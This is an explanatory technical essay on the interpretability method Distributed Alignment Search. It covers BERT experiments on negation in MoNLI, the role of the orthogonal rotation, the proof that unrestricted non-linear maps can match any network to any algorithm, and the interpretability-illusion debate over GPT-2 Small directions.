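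"A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. The second sentence doesn't entail the first, because the car may not be a taxi. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. If the man is not talking to someone in a car, he is not talking to someone in a taxi either.

| "not" in both sentences | Word in the premise | Word in the hypothesis | Answer |
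|---|---|---|---|
| no | taxi | car | entails |
| no | car | taxi | neutral |
| yes | taxi | car | neutral |
| yes | car | taxi | entails |

Negation reverses the direction of entailment, which is easy to get wrong. The first version of the DAS paper states that "not playing sitars" entails "not playing instruments", but people who aren't playing sitars may be playing drums.

The sentences in MoNLI come from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, and the replacement words come from the lexical database WordNet. MoNLI has 2,678 examples, of which 1,202 contain "not". Each pair of sentences appears in both orders, so exactly half of the examples are entailments.

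A short program solves every example:

1. Work out whether the premise's word entails the hypothesis's word.
2. Check whether the sentences contain "not".
3. If they do, return the opposite of the relation between the words. Otherwise return the relation itself.

The answer is therefore "entails" when the premise's word entails the hypothesis's word or the sentences contain "not", but not when both are true. Hierarchical equality has the same structure with the answers reversed, since its answer is True when its two variables have the same value.

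### The network and the choice of token

BERT does not learn this program from ordinary inference data. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues trained a BERT model on SNLI and tested it on MoNLI. It correctly classified 94.4% of the examples without "not" and 2.2% of the examples with it. The model evidently used the relation between the words but did not account for the negation. Adding MultiNLI, an inference dataset with many more negated sentences, to the training data barely changed the results.

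For the DAS experiment, Geiger and colleagues took a BERT-base model already trained on MultiNLI and trained it further on 10,000 examples sampled from MoNLI. MoNLI is much smaller than that, so the sample must contain repeats. After five passes, the model answered every training and held-out test example correctly.

BERT-base has twelve layers. It places a special classification token, CLS, before the first word and computes its answer from that token's state in the last layer. Geiger and colleagues chose CLS for this reason, and rotated only its 768 activations because a rotation covering all the tokens would have been far too large. They tried layers 7, 9 and 11.

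This choice makes the test harder to pass in one respect. After a swap in the CLS state, the tokens for "taxi" and "car" still have their states from the base input, and later layers can copy information from them into CLS again. The swap therefore succeeds only if the later layers rely on the information already in CLS.

In the 2020 study, Geiger and colleagues' probes of the CLS state gave a rough idea of when information reaches it. The probes could recover the relation between the words from layer 3 onwards, and the final answer from layer 5 onwards. However, their BERT model was trained differently, and the probes could not show whether it used the information at those places.

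### Three hypotheses

Geiger and colleagues again compared three high-level models that all solve the task:

- **Negation and lexical entailment.** One variable records whether the sentences contain "not", and another records whether the premise's word entails the hypothesis's word.
- **Lexical entailment only.** The relation between the words is the only intermediate variable.
- **Word identity.** The only intermediate variable is a copy of one of the two words, and the last step does all the comparing.

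The main text describes the copied word as the one in the premise, while the appendix describes it as the one in the hypothesis. The examples below use the hypothesis's word, but the argument is the same for either.

Swapping a word requires more care than swapping a relation. If the base's premise contains "car" and the source supplies "tree", the new pair has no clear answer. Geiger and colleagues therefore chose source words that were more general or more specific than the word that stayed in the base.

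Training used 24,000 counterfactual examples for the hypothesis with two variables and 10,000 for each of the others. Evaluation used another 1,920 and 1,000, respectively. With batches of 64 and five passes through the training data, each rotation received 1,875 updates for the two-variable hypothesis and just under 800 for the others.

### The results

Here $k$ is again the number of rotated coordinates per variable. The last column gives the score after rounding the best learned rotation to whole neurons.

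| Hypothesis and layer | $k = 64$ | $k = 128$ | $k = 256$ | Rounded rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and entailment, layer 7 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Negation and entailment, layer 9 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Negation and entailment, layer 11 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Entailment only, layer 7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Entailment only, layer 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
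| Entailment only, layer 11 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Word identity, layer 7 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Word identity, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Word identity, layer 11 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

In layer 9, the hypothesis with both variables reaches a perfect score at 256 coordinates each. Lexical entailment alone needs only 64 of the 768 coordinates. The answer changes whenever the program predicts it should, even though the other 704 coordinates and the states of all other tokens come from the base input.

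Layer 7 has an odd combination of scores: about 0.9 for entailment alone but only 0.65 to 0.67 for entailment and negation together. One possible reason is that the later layers get the negation from other tokens, not from what CLS holds in layer 7. Swapping negation in CLS would then do nothing, which is correct half of the time in balanced data. A joint swap would change only the entailment, which also gives the right answer about half of the time. If the three kinds of swap are equally common, the expected score is

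$$\frac{0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5}{3} \approx 0.63,$$

which is close to the observed scores. The equality network could not have produced this combination at $k = 8$, where its two variables filled the whole layer. In BERT, the word "not" has its own token outside the rotated state.

The scores for both variables are lower again in layer 11. BERT may have started to combine them by then, as the equality network did in its later layers. But the drop from 0.92 to 0.86 between 128 and 256 coordinates could also mean that none of the three runs found a good rotation.

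Overfitting is a more serious concern here than in the equality task. At $k = 256$, the two-variable intervention in BERT has 196,608 degrees of freedom, about eight for each of the 24,000 training examples. Even the smallest entailment subspace has more than four per example. The table again gives scores on the training data. Geiger and colleagues plot the scores on unseen examples in an appendix, and those better indicate how well each alignment generalises.

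### The comparison with neurons

The paper's table also has a row for the brute-force search over blocks of adjacent neurons, with scores between 0.50 and 0.64. This row matches the equality network's in all nine cells. The match appears in both the first preprint and the latest version, and one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

The row's first three scores fall from layer to layer, as the DAS scores do in the equality network, whereas in BERT the DAS scores peak in layer 9. This is weak evidence that the row belongs to the equality network. Since its origin remains uncertain, the row is best left out of the comparison for BERT.

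The search would have been a weak baseline in any case, because in BERT Geiger and colleagues tried only blocks starting at neurons 0, 64, 128, 256 and 512. At $k = 64$, these blocks cover 320 of the 768 neurons. Testing the five blocks took 198 seconds, so testing all twelve non-overlapping blocks of 64 would have taken about eight minutes, compared with 1,105 seconds (about 18 minutes) for DAS.

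The rounded rotation scores between 0.47 and 0.51. For each hypothesis, its score is identical in all three layers, although the layers hold different information. We would see this if the swaps never changed BERT's answer, because the score would then equal the share of examples whose answer should stay the same, which does not depend on the layer.

A simple model suggests why the swaps might have no effect. Suppose the relation between the words lies along one unit vector $v$, and the base and source states differ only along it. Swapping a set $T$ of neurons moves the state along $v$ by the fraction

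$$\sum_{i \in T} v_i^2$$

of the distance from base to source. If $v$ is spread evenly over 768 neurons, then swapping 256 of them moves the state a third of the way. A network that changes its answer at the midpoint would still give the base's answer.

But in practice, a direction's entries are not all equal in size. If the entries of $v$ vary like random draws from a bell curve, the 256 largest contain about 82% of its squared length, and swapping those neurons would move the state well past the midpoint. The rounding algorithm does not look for these neurons, because it depends on the arbitrary choice of axes within the learned subspace. So the low scores show that rounding destroyed the alignment, but a much better set of neurons may still exist.

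### A second rotation inside the first

A perfect score for lexical entailment does not show that the subspace holds the relation itself. The subspace could hold the two words, like a part of the adding network that stores $x$ and $y$ separately, and the later layers could compare them.

To look inside the subspace, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation with the network and the first rotation held fixed. Let $R_k$ contain the $k$ rows that the first rotation assigned to entailment. The second rotation is an orthogonal matrix $Q$ of size $k$ by $k$, and the intervention swaps only its first $m$ coordinates, where $m$ is half of $k$, rounded up:

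$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R_k^{\top} Q_m^{\top} Q_m R_k\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

$Q_m$ contains the first $m$ rows of $Q$. Rotating the axes within the subspace now matters, because $Q$ determines which half of the subspace comes from the source. It made no difference when a swap replaced all $k$ coordinates. The training loss is the same as before, but the counterfactual labels now come from the word-identity hypothesis, or from the first-object hypothesis in the equality task.

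The adding network shows how this can separate the two possibilities. Suppose a learned subspace for $S = x + y$ has two coordinates, one holding $x$ and the other $y$. If the base is (1, 3, 5) and the source is (4, 5, 6), swapping both coordinates gives 14, as a swap of $S$ should. Swapping only the coordinate for $x$ gives 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, which is the correct answer for a swap of $x$, so the split succeeds.

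Now suppose the subspace holds $S$ and a coordinate that doesn't affect the network's output. The sources (4, 5, 6) and (3, 6, 6) both have $S = 9$, so swapping in the subspace from either one gives the same output. But swapping $x$ should give 12 with the first source and 11 with the second, so no choice of $Q$ can be right for both.

The table compares the split with a direct search for the same variable in the whole hidden state, where the paper includes one of the same size:

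| Network and layer | Size of the first subspace | Size of the split | IIA of the split | IIA of a direct search of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 9 | 64 | 32 | 0.97 | – |
| BERT, layer 9 | 128 | 64 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| BERT, layer 9 | 256 | 128 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Equality, 16 neurons, layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Equality, 16 neurons, layer 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Equality, 16 neurons, layer 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.51 | – |
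| Equality, 32 neurons, layer 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | – |
| Equality, 32 neurons, layer 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Equality, 32 neurons, layer 1 | 16 | 8 | 0.51 | – |

Half of BERT's entailment subspace is enough for almost perfect accuracy on the word-identity test. In the equality network, however, no part of the left-equality subspace isolates the first object better than chance.

The direct searches in BERT must have missed better solutions. Any subspace inside the entailment subspace is also a subspace of the whole CLS state, so a direct search with 128 coordinates could have found the split that scores 0.98, but it reached only 0.93. The second rotation had a much smaller space to search, because choosing 128 directions out of 256 involves 16,384 degrees of freedom, while choosing 128 out of 768 involves 81,920.

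### Two stored words or one relation

Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT's apparent representation of lexical entailment is a "data structure" containing the identities of two words. They conclude that the representation in the equality network, by contrast, is fully abstracted from the objects being compared.

For BERT, the score of 0.97 to 0.98 is weaker evidence than it seems. Word identity already scored 0.93 to 0.96 in layer 9 without any restriction to the entailment subspace, and both results have another possible explanation. Consider a subspace that holds only the relation, with no information about which words are involved. The table shows how it would do on four word-identity swaps in sentences without "not". In each case, the word from the source's hypothesis replaces the one in the base's hypothesis:

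| Premise word in the base | Words in the source | Relation in the source | New pair of words | Relation in the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sitar | guitar, instrument | entails | sitar, instrument | entails |
| instrument | instrument, guitar | does not entail | instrument, guitar | does not entail |
| animal | pug, dog | entails | animal, dog | does not entail |
| pug | animal, dog | does not entail | pug, dog | entails |

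Copying the source's relation gives the right answer for the two swaps involving instruments and the wrong answer for the two involving animals. This is because "instrument" is always the general word in these examples and "guitar" always the specific one, whereas "dog" is general beside "pug" and specific beside "animal". If no word in the dataset were general in one pair and specific in another, the entailment and word-identity hypotheses would predict the same answer for every swap, and a subspace holding only the relation would score 1.00 for word identity.

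Such a subspace's score on the actual data would depend on how many swaps involve words like "dog". If they made a difference in 5% of the examples, the subspace would score 0.95, about the same as the score DAS found using the whole CLS state.

The make-up of MoNLI suggests that these cases are uncommon. Geiger and colleagues' 2020 paper lists how often each general word occurs in the examples with "not". "Person", "instrument" and "food" account for 392 of the 1,202 examples, or about a third. "Dog" is the general word in 88. It would most likely be the specific word in examples where the general word is "animal", "mammal" or "creature", and there are only ten of those.

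The equality data do not have this weakness. If the inputs are drawn independently, whether the source's left pair matches is unrelated to whether the source's first object matches the base's second object. A subspace that encodes only the relation therefore scores about 50% on the identity test. This difference in the data could explain why the score is 0.98 in BERT and 0.51 in the equality network, even if both networks stored a relation.

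Two further measurements could distinguish between the explanations for BERT. The first is the IIA on only the swaps where the two hypotheses predict different answers. A subspace that holds a word should still score highly on these swaps, but one that holds only the relation should get nearly all of them wrong. The second is the score of the half-size subspace on ordinary entailment swaps. It should score almost as well as the full subspace if it holds only the relation, but worse if it holds one word, because many swaps would then leave BERT comparing unrelated words such as "taxi" and "instrument".

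The evidence for the second word is also indirect. Geiger and colleagues describe splitting the subspace into one part for each word, but their table has only one column for word identity. If half of the subspace holds the hypothesis's word, the other half presumably holds the premise's, because swapping the whole subspace transfers the source's relation whatever words the base contains. This inference fails if the first half holds only the relation.

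The case for an abstract relation in the equality network depends on a failed search for the first object in one part of a layer. In three of the six settings, the split had a single coordinate, too few to hold an object made of four numbers, as in Geiger's tutorial version. The settings with four and eight coordinates are more informative, and they also stayed at 0.51. But direct searches of the whole layer had already failed to find the first object, so failing to find it in one part adds little evidence.

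Both searches also cover only linear subspaces, so they can't show that the network has discarded the first object. Sutter and colleagues scored near 50% for the first object with a non-linear map too. They attribute this to the map's limited capacity, because the hidden states still seem to encode the object's identity.

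## What the orthogonality constraint contributes

Geiger and colleagues define a distributed interchange intervention for any invertible function that maps a hidden state to new coordinates. They add that differentiable non-linear functions would also be well defined, but harder to implement efficiently. DAS searches only over orthogonal matrices, a restriction the definition doesn't require. This restriction affects both which variables DAS can find and how much we can conclude from a high IIA.

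### Four classes of alignment map

An alignment map is an invertible function $\phi$ that the researcher applies before the swap and undoes after it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big[\,D\,\phi(h_{\text{source}}) + (I - D)\,\phi(h_{\text{base}})\,\big].$$

As before, $D$ keeps the $k$ coordinates that belong to the variable. The choice of $\phi$ carries an assumption about how the network stores its variables:

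| Alignment map | Assumption | Encodings it misses |
|---|---|---|
| None (whole neurons) | Each variable has its own neurons | Variables that share neurons |
| Orthogonal matrix | Each variable has a linear subspace perpendicular to the others | Subspaces at other angles, curved encodings |
| Any invertible matrix | Each variable has a linear subspace, at any angle to the others | Curved encodings |
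| Invertible non-linear function | The hidden state contains the necessary information in some form | Almost none |

Each class includes the ones above it, so a perfect search would never score lower after moving down a row.

Sutter and colleagues link these maps to competing views of how networks encode information. Searching over neurons relies on the privileged bases hypothesis, which gives individual neurons a special role. DAS relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces. DAS also assumes slightly more, because everything a swap should preserve has to be perpendicular to the variable's subspace.

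### Perpendicular and slanted projections

With an invertible matrix $X$ in place of the rotation, the swap becomes

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + E\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}), \qquad E = X^{-1} D X.$$

$E$ is still a projection, since applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. But it need not be orthogonal, unlike the projection $P$ in DAS.

A variant of the adding network shows the difference. Its activations are $a = 2S + w$ and $b = S + 2w$, and its output is $(a + b)/3 = S + w$. Raising $S$ moves the hidden state along (2, 1), and raising $w$ moves it along (1, 2). These directions are only 37 degrees apart. The base (1, 3, 5) has activations 13 and 14, and the source (4, 5, 6) has 24 and 21. Putting the source's $S$ into the base should give activations of 23 and 19, and an output of 14.

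Projecting the difference (11, 7) perpendicularly onto (2, 1) gives (11.6, 5.8), and the output is 14.8. The extra 0.8 comes from $w$, which is larger by one in the source. An axis along (2, −1) is perpendicular to the direction for $w$, so the difference in $w$ no longer contributes, but the output then rises by only a fifth of the change in $S$, to 10. No single axis gives the right output for every pair of inputs.

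Now take

$$X = \frac13\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

This matrix shrinks the hidden state to a third of its length along the diagonal (1, 1) and leaves the direction (1, −1) alone. That widens the angle between the two variables to 90 degrees, so $Xh = (S, w)$. Swapping the first coordinate and undoing the stretch gives

$$E = \frac13\begin{bmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{bmatrix},$$

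which turns (11, 7) into (10, 5). The activations become 23 and 19, as they should. The projection was perpendicular in the stretched coordinates, but in the original ones it moves the state along (2, 1) while ignoring any difference along (1, 2).

In DAS, the choice of subspace determines both the directions in which the swap can move the state and the differences between states that the swap ignores. A general invertible matrix allows these to be chosen independently, which doubles the degrees of freedom from $k(d-k)$ to $2k(d-k)$. For a swap of $k = 8$ coordinates in a layer of $d = 16$ neurons, the number rises from 64 to 128.

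The extra freedom allows slanted projections, which can lengthen the difference between two states by a factor of up to $1/\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the smallest angle between the directions the projection keeps and those it ignores. Perpendicular projections never lengthen it. The maximum factor is 1.7 at 37 degrees and more than 11 at 5 degrees. When the factor is large, a swap could push the hidden state far outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. The inverse of $X$ also becomes numerically unreliable when $X$ nearly flattens some direction, which rotations never do.

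The orthogonality constraint is more restrictive for some variables than for others. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are usually within a few degrees of perpendicular, so variables encoded along them would mix little when assigned to perpendicular subspaces. Related concepts are harder to separate, because the overlapping patterns that Hinton and colleagues described are not perpendicular.

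*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) uses the wider class in a study of recurrent networks. It replaces the rotation with $X(h + b)$, where $X$ is an invertible symmetric matrix, like the one above, and $b$ is a learned shift. The shift cancels when the map is inverted, so any gain over DAS must come from $X$ not being orthogonal.

Multiplying the rotation by a single scaling factor adds less freedom than allowing any invertible matrix. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extends DAS to swaps between networks and gives each network $i$ a matrix $c_i Q_i$, where $Q_i$ is a rotation and $c_i$ is a number. Grant calls these maps invertible linear transformations, but the projections they define are still orthogonal. In swaps within one network, $c_i$ cancels and the method reduces to DAS. The scaling matters only for swaps between networks, where the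 ratio of the two factors converts one network's scale to the other's.

Grant tested the method on recurrent networks that count the items in a sequence and then produce the same number of response tokens. Four shared coordinates were enough to transfer the behaviour between networks, about as many as DAS needed within one. Model stitching, which replaces the whole hidden state with a mapped state from the other network, worked almost perfectly with a matrix of rank two. Grant's stitching matrix was also orthogonal, so orthogonality can't explain why stitching needed fewer dimensions. Stitching needs only one suitable state for each behaviour, whereas a partial swap has the separate constraint that the swapped coordinates must work with whatever remains of the base state.

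### Variables stored along a curve

No matrix can separate some encodings. Suppose two neurons store one variable as an angle and another as a distance from the origin:

$$h = r\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta).$$

The base has $r = 1$ and $\theta = 0$, so its state is (1, 0). The source has $r = 2$ and $\theta = 90^\circ$, so its state is (0, 2). Swapping only the angle should give (0, 1), but swapping both coordinates gives (0, 2).

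Other linear swaps fail as well. The source contributes $E h_{\text{source}}$, which doubles when the source's $r$ doubles, but the correct result doesn't depend on the source's $r$. $E h_{\text{source}}$ would therefore have to be zero for every source, and the swap would do nothing. A map to polar coordinates solves the problem because it makes $r$ and $\theta$ separate coordinates.

DAS can sometimes isolate a variable encoded on a curve. If the angle were the only variable in this plane, DAS could swap the whole plane with $k = 2$. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found that language models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Whether a rotation can isolate such a variable depends on what else the network stores in the same subspace.

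### What a rotation can find in an untrained network

A more flexible map can also find structure that the network did not learn in training. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by running DAS on networks with frozen random weights, which performed at chance (50%) on the equality task. They kept the input at 16 numbers and varied the size of the hidden layers.

In small networks, DAS could not raise IIA above chance, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Geiger and colleagues had predicted this, because a larger layer contains more random structure for the search to exploit. The search space also grows quickly with layer size. If a variable gets half the coordinates, its subspace has 64 degrees of freedom in a layer of 16 neurons and 640,000 in a layer of 1,600.

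They concluded that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". That fits the results for the small networks, including those the size of the trained networks in the main experiment. In the oversized networks, however, DAS produced some of the predicted behaviour from a network that couldn't do the task. Orthogonality limits this effect but doesn't prevent it, so a study of a very wide layer needs an untrained control of the same width.

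### Any network can match any algorithm

Without a restriction on the map, the test loses its content altogether. Sutter and colleagues prove that, for any network and any high-level model of its task, some set of invertible maps makes every interchange intervention produce the counterfactual label. They use one map per layer and make five assumptions:

- **Countable inputs.** The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
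- **No lost information.** Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
- **Reachable outputs.** In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and neurons to give each high-level variable its own coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- **A correct network.** The network solves the task.

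Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights and exact arithmetic satisfy the second assumption with probability one. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though they consider it reasonable in practice. The last is necessary because, without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel and leave the network's own answer.

The proof works by turning the map into a lookup table. Suppose a network adds three digits, and one of its layers gives every input a different hidden state. Because there are only countably many such states but uncountably many real numbers, a map can assign coordinates that each identify the entire input on their own. Swapping one coordinate from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 3, 5) then creates a combination of coordinates that no ordinary input produces and that identifies both inputs completely.

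Since ordinary inputs never produce this combination, the inverse map can send it to any unused hidden state. We choose a state that leads to the output 14 to support the hypothesis that the network adds the first two digits first, or one that leads to 12 to support the hypothesis that it adds the last two first. Each output has uncountably many suitable states, so the map can stay invertible by never using the same state twice. Both hypotheses then pass every test, whatever the network computes.

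### Non-linear maps in practice

The map in the proof need not be continuous, and gradient descent might never produce anything like it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps on real tasks. They used a reversible residual network (RevNet), which splits a vector into two halves and repeatedly adds a learned function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same functions in reverse order inverts the map exactly.

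The first experiment was a repeat of the hierarchical equality experiment, with 16 neurons per layer, 1.28 million training swaps and 10,000 test swaps. It compared a RevNet with orthogonal matrices and with a greedy search that added one neuron at a time to each variable. The neuron search generally did worst. Scores with orthogonal matrices dropped between layers 1 and 3, as they had in the original experiment. With a ten-layer RevNet, both equality hypotheses scored almost perfectly in every layer.

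In layer 3, the 75% limit on rotations applies to every invertible matrix, because the network only adds separate contributions from the source and the base. The RevNet can get a near-perfect score there because its inverse can combine the source and base parts before returning them to the network, so the map, rather than the network alone, computes the comparison.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example in which an invertible map does part of the computation. One model of the equality task stores the left equality and the final answer, then copies the answer to its output. Another stores both equalities and compares them. An invertible map converts the first model into the second, because the right pair is equal exactly when the left equality and the final answer have the same truth value. To swap the left equality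 while preserving the right one, this map must work out the right equality, insert the new left one and recompute the answer. A perfect score would then suggest that the first model compares the equalities after this layer, although it has already done so.

Untrained networks give further evidence that a non-linear map can produce high IIA through its own computation rather than the network's. On equality networks with random weights, the most complex RevNet map reached an IIA of over 80% in layer 1, in the best of five runs. As the networks were trained, simpler maps gradually reached similar IIA.

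Sutter and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the right answer. The task used six objects, and the correct output was the truth value of

$$(x_1 = x_2 \text{ and } x_3 = x_4) \ \text{ or } \ (x_3 = x_4 \text{ and } x_5 = x_6).$$

One algorithm computes the two bracketed conditions and joins them with "or". Another computes "$x_3 = x_4$" and "$x_1 = x_2$ or $x_5 = x_6$", then joins these with "and". Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to make one network implement the first algorithm and another implement the second. With orthogonal maps in layer 2, the algorithm that each network had learned scored perfectly, while the other scored only about 0.75 or 0.65. With RevNets, the difference almost vanished. This is the most direct evidence that restricting the map to rotations helps, since the method could then identify the right algorithm, which it could not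 do with the more flexible map.

### Indirect objects in Pythia

The language-model experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the names in the complete sentence follow the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues swapped half the coordinates in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters.

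Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the RevNets aligned models of every size with the algorithm, and did so perfectly when the weights were random. Although the 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer RevNet scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Orthogonal maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy.

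These results changed when the test sentences used names missing from the map's training data. Even complex maps then failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, so the earlier success with random weights had evidently depended on particular names. On the trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly and the orthogonal map did reasonably well.

### A substantive assumption or a guard against overfitting

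Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is not enough to explain a network without an assumption about how it encodes information. On this reading, the orthogonal matrix is part of the hypothesis. A high IIA supports the claim that the network uses the variable and stores it linearly, while a low one may mean only that the encoding isn't linear. Without the assumption, there is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

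Researchers faced the same problem with probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task instead of revealing what the network encodes. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorise and plotting its accuracy against its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues consider the debate unresolved. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case and using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encodings. Intuitively, they think the Pythia results favour such encodings, but they say they can't justify this formally.

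Another interpretation emphasises generalisation. The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data, and Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as extreme overfitting. Their equality experiments show this difference. When they tested whether the network stores the first object, a RevNet trained on 1,000 swaps scored over 99% on those same swaps, but one trained on 1.28 million could not memorise them and stayed below 55%.

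Geiger and Icard, who helped develop DAS, take a similar position in their paper with Harding. They relate the question to the old "triviality arguments" in philosophy, according to which almost any physical system implements almost any computation if we can map the system's states to the computation's states however we like. They accept that looser maps can justify too many claims about what a system represents, and argue that such issues are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

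Testing on new data exposes a lookup table, as the unseen names did, but it is less effective against a map that has learned to do part of the task. The RevNets scored over 80% on untrained equality networks with new test inputs, and their near-perfect scores in layer 3 also came from new inputs. A linear map can't compare two truth values, however much data it trains on, so the orthogonality constraint rules out a kind of false success that testing on held-out data would miss.

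This argument supports linear maps in general more than orthogonal ones. All the linear maps Sutter and colleagues tested were orthogonal, so they did not test slanted projections. The more recent *Parasite Features* reports that rotations fail on tasks that need more flexible maps, but that adding a general linear map to the rotation makes spurious causal pathways easier to find.

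## When a subspace passes the test but the network does not use it

Restricting the map to rotations prevents it from computing the answer itself, as a non-linear map can. But a subspace with a high IIA still may not hold the variable when the network runs normally, because a swap can activate a pathway from the source input to the output that plays no part in ordinary runs.

### A swap along a diagonal

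Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input through three hidden neurons:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The third neuron carries $x$ to the output. The first neuron also holds $x$, but its output weight is zero, so its direction is called causally disconnected. The second has an output weight of 2 but is zero on every input, so its direction is called dormant.

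Take a base of 1 and a source of 5. Their hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and a swap along one direction gives:

| Direction swapped | New hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| first neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| diagonal between the first two, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The two states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (2, 2, 0). This part comes from the first neuron, but adding it also changes the second neuron, which changes the output. The intervention works for every base and source, so the diagonal has an IIA of 100%, although neither neuron contributes to the output in a normal run.

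If the axis makes an angle $\varphi$ with the first neuron, the swap changes the second neuron by $4\cos\varphi\sin\varphi = 2\sin 2\varphi$. Because the map is orthogonal, this change is at most half the difference in the first neuron, and it reaches that maximum at 45 degrees. In this network, the output weight of 2 compensates for the halving.

### The illusion in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They used texts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads, which move information between tokens, record at the last token whether the repeated name came first or second. This happens mostly in layers 7 and 8, and heads in later layers use the record to pick the other name.

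Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which expands 768 activations to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back to 768. The MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task, but it has many disconnected directions because its output weights map at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions to zero. These dimensions form the nullspace of the weights.

The researchers trained one-dimensional DAS inside this MLP and also in the residual stream after layer 8. The residual stream is the running total of all earlier outputs at a token, and it carries all the information that later layers receive about that token's earlier processing. They measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the other name.

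| What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference | Predictions changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same direction without its nullspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

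Every direction in the residual stream can affect at least one later component, so the last row uses the nullspace of the three attention heads that are mostly responsible for choosing the name.

The direction in the MLP behaves like the diagonal in the three-neuron network. Its effect mostly disappears when the disconnected part is removed, and swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. Its two parts have similar lengths, 0.65 and 0.75, as expected from the 45-degree argument. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks.

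Makelov and colleagues expect the same problem in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Such an MLP can usually produce the direction that the later component reads, because its output weights reach the whole residual stream. Its activations also tend to separate the inputs, since they are computed from a residual stream that already separates them. Neither property requires the MLP to have learned the task. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

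### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They argue mainly that hidden states vary in directions that depend on the inputs, and nothing requires those directions to be perpendicular to the nullspace of the next weights. In the three-neuron network, all normal states lie along (1, 0, 1), which has a component in the nullspace. A direction that the network uses may therefore also have a large nullspace component.

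In their example, they apply the nullspace check to the third neuron, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a nullspace part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5 and keeps only 20% of the original effect, so the check would wrongly reject this neuron.

That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45. Rescaling the remainder to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, removes the discrepancy, because the new state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. But the misleading diagonal has a remainder in the same direction, so it also gives 5 after rescaling. Both directions then pass the check, which is still a failure, though the opposite of the one in the reply.

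A change of axes makes a better case against calling the diagonal an illusion. Let $a = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b = (h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt2$. The output becomes

$$y = \sqrt2\,a - \sqrt2\,b + h_3 = x - x + x.$$

In this description the network holds three copies of $x$, two of which cancel. The diagonal is the first copy, and swapping it alone breaks the cancellation. The network computes the same function under either description, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

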